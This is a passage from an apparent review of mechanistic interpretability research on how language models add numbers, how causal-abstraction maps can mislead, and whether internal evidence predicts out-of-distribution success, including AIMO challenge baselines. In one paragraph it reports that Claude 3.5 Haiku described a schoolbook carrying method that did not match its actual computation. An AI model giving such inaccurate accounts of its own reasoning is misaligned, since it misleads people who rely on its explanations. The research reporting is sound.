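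The cosine and sine for each *T* place a number on a circle, at a position that repeats every *T* numbers. On the circle for 10, for example, 36 and 46 are in the same place because they have the same last digit. The plain *a* keeps rising while these positions repeat, so the shape is a helix, like a coiled spring.

On this account, the model adds by rotation, as if moving the hand of a clock. Take 36 + 47. On the circle for 10, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° (the position for 6) and 47 is at 252° (the position for 7). The angles add up to 468°, which is one full turn plus 108°, the position for 3. On the circle for 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles of 129.6° and 169.2° add up to 298.8°, the position for 83. The circle for 100 is enough to give the answer in principle, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could turn 83 into 82 or 84. The circle for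 10 helps prevent this error because it puts those answers 36° apart.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number, then inserted the helix fitted for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. At the last token, they found a helix for the sum. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 built this helix, and later layers turned it into an answer.

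This is strong evidence about how the models represent numbers, but weaker evidence about how they add. Any method of addition starts with the two numbers and ends with their sum, so finding all three doesn't identify the steps between. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*,

but they couldn't isolate this calculation in the network.

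Lindsey and colleagues give a third description in their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, their attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That explanation is common in the text models learn from, but it didn't match the graph.

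### Whether these accounts conflict

The heuristics and helix accounts are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and found that MLPs in the later layers do most of the computation. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 2 will respond differently to odd and even numbers, and one that uses the circle with period 10 will respond to particular last digits. A neuron that uses the circle with period 100, or the linear term *a*, can respond to a range of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at individual neurons in GPT-J and found that the neurons' inputs rise and fall with these periods. Many of the heuristic neurons may therefore be parts of a network that takes helices as input.

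The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for approximate size and another for the last digit, also resemble this arrangement, but nobody has shown that Haiku uses the same representation as GPT-J.

The remaining disagreement is about whether one rule governs all the neurons. If the model rotates one helix by the angle of the other, the same calculation should work for every pair of numbers. If training has produced separate patterns that happen to overlap, there may be pairs that none of them covers. Neither study rules out a mixture. Replacing the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with values from the helix formula preserved about 75% of the performance those neurons contributed, so the formula is incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation could be one of several methods a model uses, and found weaker evidence for it in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models they tested. Even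 among very small transformers trained only on modular addition, some learn a version of the clock algorithm and others learn a different one called the pizza.

The studies also cover different problems. Nikankin and colleagues included subtraction, multiplication and division, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained multiplication and division less well than addition. Both teams studied models that represent a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that represents each digit as a separate token could use a different method, perhaps one closer to the method taught in school.

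### Whether a set of heuristics can count as reasoning

A set of heuristics can amount to an algorithm if it covers every case, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast the two. For example, a model can get 36 + 59 = 95 if it can determine that the sum ends in 5 and narrow it down to ten consecutive whole numbers, because exactly one of them ends in 5. The same method works for any other sum. The model may use a memorised table for the last digits, just as a child may memorise that 6 + 9 is 15 before learning to carry.

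Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it works in general. GPT-J's method fails this test because the model got a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Llama3.1-8B comes much closer, with 98% of the same sums correct, but this result doesn't show how it would handle numbers that span several tokens.

Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong matched at least as many heuristic neurons as problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. So the model seems to have relevant rules for the problems it gets wrong, but to apply them too weakly or unevenly. A written algorithm for addition works equally well on every problem, though a person who knows how to add can still make mistakes.

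Whether any of this is *reasoning* depends mostly on the definition. It would probably count under Mondorf and Plank's broad definition. Nwadike and colleagues require each step to depend on the results of earlier steps, which would exclude two fixed paths running in parallel. But their definition would also exclude the schoolbook method, which follows a fixed recipe, so the model's use of heuristics can't be the reason it is excluded.

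Addition is also only the last step of the shrimp problem. The model first has to work out that 15 and 30 are the numbers to add, and none of these experiments tests that.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations as the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can take any form, then, under certain assumptions, some map perfectly aligns any network with any algorithm for the task the network solves.

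For example, suppose a model is given only problems with the original rates and uses the halving shortcut, dividing the number of shrimps by two. A flexible map can translate the model's activation for 90 shrimps into "peeling 15, sautéing 30", since both times follow from the number of shrimps. If the researcher changes the sautéing time to 40, the map must turn "peeling 15, sautéing 40" back into an activation. No real problem produces that pair of times, because sautéing always takes twice as long as peeling at these rates. The map can therefore turn the pair into the activation for 110 shrimps, which no real problem uses either, because 110 shrimps don't fill whole batches. The model then halves 110 and prints 55, as the algorithm predicts, even though the model never computed a sautéing time.

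The theorem requires every layer to preserve enough information to tell all inputs apart. For each possible output, every layer must also have some activation that leads to it. The network needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic, though they may not hold exactly.

They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm whose only variable records the order of the names. With a flexible map, even models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%. Models with random weights can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the ability.

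One reply is to test the map on new kinds of inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it may not be possible to learn that map from limited data, and it may not work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, its IIA was low. By contrast, the map for Alpaca still worked when the price limits changed.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, while a complex map's IIA was nearly perfect from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that researchers know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, though some small networks do represent variables this way. The number helix is less of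 an exception than it looks because, although curved, it lies within a flat nine-dimensional space that a rotation could isolate.

Sutter and colleagues find the linear map's pattern suggestive but say they can't formally justify the preference. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that rotations can mislead as well. In its example, a map makes the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is plural. The map combines the direction that does control the verb with a neuron that has no effect on the output, much like the inactive pathway Makelov and colleagues described.

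The objection seems right about the definition but less damaging to careful experiments. A high IIA means little by itself, but much more if the map is simple, works on values it wasn't trained on, and fails on a network with random weights.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one algorithm may pass the test, even with strict limits on the map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

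There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on the network, and both reached an IIA of 100%, each in several different sets of neurons. They then reversed the order and looked first for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone. They found many, and could interpret the neurons in each one in more than one way.

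*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given network can be mapped to a given algorithm in more than one way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. A pragmatic one is to accept any explanation that lets us predict the network's behaviour or change it as we want, even if that explanation isn't unique. Someone who wants to know how a model will respond to a new sautéing time may not care which of two equally accurate algorithms is the true one. Those who want a single explanation can set stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence.

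The XOR network may also exaggerate the problem. It has only four possible inputs, so there are few swaps on which two algorithms could disagree. The shrimp problem allows many more swaps. A solver could calculate the sautéing time by multiplying the number of batches by the minutes per batch, or by dividing the minutes per batch by the batch size and multiplying by the number of shrimps. Swapping the number of batches can separate these methods because the second never computes it, while swapping only the sautéing time can't because both give 55. But larger networks allow more candidate algorithms and more places to look for them, so it is hard to say whether the problem shrinks or grows with size.

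Two explanations that pass the same test can both be correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, appeared to use both a two-step route and a direct one to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". If a model computes an answer in two ways, a good test should detect both.

### Scoring the methods

Interpretability methods can go wrong in many ways, so researchers need a way to compare them. Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to do this, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used it. The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and uses only tasks on which a model is at least 75% accurate. Final scores come from test data that the competitors can't see.

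One part of the benchmark scores circuits. It keeps a circuit's components working, replaces the rest with activations from a different input, and computes

(*m*<sub>circuit</sub> − *m*<sub>empty</sub>)/(*m*<sub>model</sub> − *m*<sub>empty</sub>),

where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer and "empty" means that nothing is left in the circuit. The benchmark repeats this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. One overall score is the average gap from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, random circuits scored 0.75 and two existing methods scored 0.00. Researchers can therefore find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic very well, but a circuit score doesn't show what those parts compute.

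The other part tests whether a method can find a named variable and scores the method by IIA. The only team to enter submitted two methods, which extend distributed alignment search with non-linear functions. The table shows IIA in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer. "Whole activation" means swapping the entire activation without trying to isolate the variable.

| Variable | Whole activation | Distributed alignment search | Simpler new method | More complex new method |
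|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 62 | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 64 | 79 | 78 |
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 68 | 91 | – | 94 |
| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | 45 | 65 | 65 | – |

The carried 1 is a variable in the schoolbook method that Claude 3.5 Haiku described. The sum 36 + 52 = 88 has no carry, so if a model uses this method, inserting the carry from 36 + 59 should change its answer to 98. A model that combines a rough size with a last digit has no separate carry to swap, so it shouldn't reliably give 98. The best scores, 65% for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-2-2B, fit the evidence that such models don't add in the schoolbook way. They could also mean that the methods failed to isolate a carry that is there.

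That ambiguity is a weakness of the benchmark. The variables are known parts of an algorithm, but nobody has established that the models use them. If a model doesn't compute the carry, an accurate method should score badly on that variable, yet the benchmark ranks methods with higher scores as better. Arad and colleagues recognise this risk and cite Sutter and colleagues' warning that a flexible method may find variables that the model doesn't contain. The more complex new method uses its extra network only during training, which may limit the risk, but Arad and colleagues still call for more controls. One option would be to also run every method on models with random weights and lower its score for any variable it finds there.

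## Predicting from internal evidence whether success will carry over

A model can score perfectly on the shrimp template and still fail to round up when a batch is only partly full, but interpreting its internals might reveal this. If researchers found that the model divides by the batch size and never rounds up, they could predict, before testing it, that it will fail with 100 shrimps in batches of 30.

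This is a stronger test of an interpretation than an interchange intervention, which checks how the model responds when someone alters its activations. Researchers use the interpretation to predict what the model will do on problems that weren't used to form it. They call problems "in-distribution" if they resemble the ones used to form the interpretation, and "out-of-distribution" if they differ systematically from them.

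### Scoring the predictions

Most methods give each new problem a score, and a higher score means the model is more likely to succeed. Suppose a method scores five problems. The model solves the ones with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and fails the ones with 0.8 and 0.3. This gives six pairs of one solved and one failed problem. The AUC is the fraction of these pairs in which the solved problem has the higher score. Here it is 4/6, or about 0.67, because 0.9 is higher than both failed problems' scores, while 0.7 and 0.4 are higher than only 0.3. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

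The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave it at 0.67, so a user can't work out from a good AUC how high a score must be for the answer to deserve trust.

### Checking that a known variable is still in use

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used tasks for which earlier research had proposed an algorithm. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. In one task, the price comparison that Wu and colleagues had studied in Alpaca, the model must say whether a price is between two limits.

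Their main method is counterfactual simulation. For the price task, it works roughly like this:

1. Take familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and use distributed alignment search to find the part of the activation that records whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Give the model a new kind of prompt, such as one with prices in lira instead of dollars, and note its answer. If it says yes, it should have recorded that the price is above the lower limit.
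3. Copy that part of the activation into several familiar prompts. If the price in one of them is too low, the answer should change from no to yes, as in the swaps on Alpaca.
4. Score the new answer by the share of familiar prompts in which the model now gives the predicted answer.

A low score suggests that the model got its answer to the lira question in some other way, which makes the answer less trustworthy.

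Value probing takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier on the same part of the activation to distinguish the variable's possible values, here "above" and "not above". The score for a new prompt is the classifier's probability for the more likely value, so an activation that lies between the two groups gets a low score. One weakness is that a wrong answer will score well if the activation clearly encodes the wrong value.

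Huang and colleagues compared these methods with three others. They trained one probe to predict right answers from background features, meaning what remains of the activation after removing the variable. Another probe used the whole activation at the last token of the prompt, whatever its role. The third method measured the model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Half of the answers in each test set were right. The table shows the AUC in the familiar format and after one change to each task.

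| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Background features | Last token | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between limits, in lira | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.79 → 0.63 |
| Name mentioned only once, with Chinese names | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 0.74 → 0.54 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.94 → 0.77 |
| Country of a city, with different examples | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.69 |
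| Exam questions, with a distracting option | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.77 |
| Pretending not to know Harry Potter, reworded | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.74 |

In the familiar formats, the last-token probe did better than counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks. But its AUC on the price task fell from 0.96 to 0.63 when the currency changed, so it had evidently learned cues that held only in the familiar formats. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes that Huang and colleagues tried, and its average AUC was almost 14% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent. Confidence was clearly the best method in one case, when the Harry Potter passages were longer (0.93 against 0.86).

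These results support the idea that the features a model uses predict its success in new situations better than features that only correlate with right answers. However, none of the tasks is much like the shrimp problem. The price comparison needs two checks, and the others mostly need recall or following an instruction. For the exam questions, the only known variable was the position of the chosen option, so the method could test how the model turned its choice into a letter but not how it made the choice.

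Counterfactual simulation also requires the model's answer to the new prompt, since it estimates whether that answer is right. The activation distance that Mondorf and colleagues use to find hard versions of a template requires the answer too. It is harder to predict how a model will handle new problems using only familiar ones.

### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made such a forecast in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to accept or reject strings of brackets. The strings to accept, such as `(())`, had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested. The strings to reject, such as `)`, had neither property. A model could therefore classify every string correctly by either counting brackets or checking the nesting. Its response to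 new strings such as `))((` shows which rule it learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they differed widely in how they handled new ones. Some counted, and some mostly checked the nesting. Eighteen one-layer models accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the ones they had to reject.

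Li and colleagues then looked at the models' attention on familiar strings only. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened, which is what someone checking the nesting would look for. Among the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, about a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

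The researchers tested whether the heads produced the rule by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that always favoured the badly nested places got worse at applying the nesting rule. But in other models, what a head favoured depended on whether more brackets had closed than opened by the end of the string. Those models got better at applying the nesting rule, so their heads had hindered it, even though having such heads was a sign that a model used the rule.

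This result depends on classifying the heads by what they do on the new strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have seen. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing either type tended to make models worse at nesting. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turn statements into questions, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference. Li and colleagues present the opposite effect in the bracket models only as proof that such cases exist.

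A feature inside a model can predict success without causing it, because the same training may produce both the feature and the rule the model uses. Suppose some models trained on many problems about batches learn to round a partly full batch up to a whole one, and also develop a neuron that responds to the word "batch". The neuron's presence would predict which models succeed with 100 shrimps, even if disabling it didn't change their answers.

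Conversely, a value can affect every answer without showing which answers are wrong. This happens with the sautéing time if a model always calculates it correctly but sometimes makes a mistake in the final addition. Huang and colleagues found something similar in earlier layers, where some representations strongly controlled the answer but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its answer is right.

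The result of a causal test on familiar problems may not carry over to new ones either. Flattening attention lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but it often had large effects on new strings. Anyone who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

By-products predict less reliably when the models themselves change. For bracket models held out at random, the presence of a head predicted the nesting rule with an AUC of 0.85. Looking inside the models was unnecessary, though, because their depth, width and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.95. When the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the training data, the AUC fell to 0.54 for those settings, which is close to chance, and to 0.73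 for the heads.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Researchers can't train hundreds of copies of a large reasoning model to see which patterns go with which rules. They have a few finished models and many problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies the test in that situation, as a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026. It is named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change.

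The changes include rewording a problem, renaming its variables, moving it to a different setting, and adding typos or irrelevant information. Mathematicians write a template for each problem, with the solution as a short program. One template has slots for the three sides of a triangle and a program that calculates the answer in seven steps.

The organisers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 for testing, half of which had not appeared online. With at least 8 of the best models from the olympiad, they expect about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Teams can use a model's weights, activations and token probabilities. The organisers rank entries by accuracy.

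The labelling rule differs between the text and the formula. In the text, a model is robust on a problem only if it answers all the changed versions correctly. In the formula, it is robust unless it fails on a majority of them, so a model that gets six versions out of ten right would qualify. Štefánik and colleagues plan to leave out cases that aren't clear-cut, which would make the difference matter less but would also remove many of the cases that are hardest to predict.

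Another planned change removes a condition so that the problem has no solution. On one such problem, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. A model with a sound method might still fail to notice the missing condition, so this change tests something other than whether its method still works with new names or wording.

Newer models also did worse on some changed problems. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% when the triangle problem was reworded, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60% to 30% when typos were added to another problem. These are selected examples, and all the published percentages are multiples of ten. If each comes from ten attempts, a fall from six right answers to three could easily be luck.

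The competition's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describes a slightly different design. For each problem, the competition provides either the highest-ranked model that passes every check or the highest-ranked one that fails at least one. If the same few models appear repeatedly in each role, an entry could do well just by recognising the model, much as depth and weight decay were enough to predict the bracket models.

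### What the first baselines show

Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on the activation at the last token of the problem reached an accuracy of up to 58.37% (± 7.5), and a method using confidence signals from the model's chain of thought reached up to 69.23% (± 10.13). Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

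The confidence signals come from *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026), which tracks the model's uncertainty as it writes and summarises the curve by features such as its average, its slope and how closely it follows a straight line. This doesn't require knowing what algorithm the model follows. In one example, Qwen 3 used the wrong ratio in a GSM-Symbolic problem and answered 200% instead of 25%. Small peaks in uncertainty marked the steps where it went wrong, but the largest peaks came at the start of the text and at the "Final Answer" heading. Grünefeld and colleagues attribute those largest peaks to how the text splits into tokens.

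Both baseline scores are averages over ten rounds of cross-validation, in which the classifier trains on nine-tenths of the data and predicts the rest. Štefánik and colleagues don't define the figures after the "±", and the conclusion depends on what they mean. The table shows the approximate 95% interval for each average under three possible definitions.

| Meaning of "±" | Probe | Confidence signals |
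|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ten rounds | 54% to 63% | 63% to 76% |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 51% to 66% | 59% to 79% |
| Standard error of the average | 43% to 73% | 49% to 89% |

Confidence signals probably beat guessing, since their interval excludes 50% on two readings and barely includes it on the third. The evidence that the probe beats guessing is weaker. The data also don't establish that confidence signals beat the probe. The 11-point gap would be convincing only on the first reading, and even then the intervals are too narrow, because the ten rounds share most of their training data. A paired comparison of the two methods on the same cases would be more informative. The words "up to" suggest that these are the best results from several types of classifier, which would inflate both scores somewhat.

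The final test will also have limits, because its 240 cases come from only 30 problems. If the cases were independent, an accuracy of 69% would have a standard error of 3 points. If a problem that is fragile for one model tends to be fragile for all of them, the standard error could approach 8 points, and the test couldn't reliably distinguish a good entry from a slightly better one. The organisers plan paired tests between entries, which should help.

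They scheduled the final leaderboard and report for 1 December 2026, before a workshop on 11 December. The two baselines appear to be the only public scores for this task so far.

### Looking inside or running the variations

Changing the problem and running the model again usually takes less effort than predicting from internal evidence whether it will still succeed. The challenge's labels come from running such variations, so a method that could run the same ones would almost always be right. The best baseline is wrong about three times in ten.

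An entry won't have the hidden templates, but it may not need them. It could reword each problem or add typos, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, and count how often the model's answers agree. The rules allow "any other black-box statistics", and each entry gets up to an hour per problem on eight GPUs. None of the three baselines the organisers plan to provide works this way; the third estimates how much the model has memorised from its training data. Until someone runs such a check, a good score from an internal method won't show that examining the model's internals was worthwhile.

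The study by Huang and colleagues also lacks this comparison, but its accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 96% of the price questions right in dollars and 91% in lira. One could check each lira answer by asking the question again in dollars and trusting the answer only if the two agree. This check would have an AUC of 0.78 if every question the model gets wrong in dollars is also wrong in lira, and 0.98 if no question is wrong in both. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.86, within that range, but it needs a separate run for every familiar prompt it uses, while the check needs only one extra run.

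Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared a probe with behavioural methods. They wrote 155 sets of four physics problems, and the problems within each set differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to find the kinetic energy of an object, and the irrelevant detail is the floor area of the laboratory. The model correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave to that answer was almost three times lower when the floor area was 80 square metres than when it was 10.

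Their probe predicted which sets would show a marked drop in probability with an AUC of 0.76. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.73, a difference too small to be conclusive. The probe beat all the behavioural methods, including one that ran two versions and compared the outputs. But if that method compared only the answers, it could not have detected cases like the floor area, where every answer is right.

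The 0.76 also comes from averaging activations over all four versions of a problem. Someone who has run all four and knows the answer can measure the drop directly, without a probe. The useful figure is the 0.75 that a probe reached from a single version. When a system has to flag risky questions before answering them, that probe avoids running the other three versions, but it predicts changes in confidence, not wrong answers.

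A probe may also detect little more than how hard a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations early in the reasoning reveal that an answer will be wrong. Once it controlled for question difficulty, the activations added little to predictions across different questions, though they could still help to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The AIMO probe could have this weakness too, because a model that barely solves a problem is more likely to fail when the problem changes.

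So far, internal methods have not been shown to work better than running the variations, where that is possible. They are more useful when nobody knows which variations to run. For example, a detailed account of how a model computes the number of batches could lead someone to suspect that it never rounds up, which they could then test by giving it a problem with 100 shrimps.
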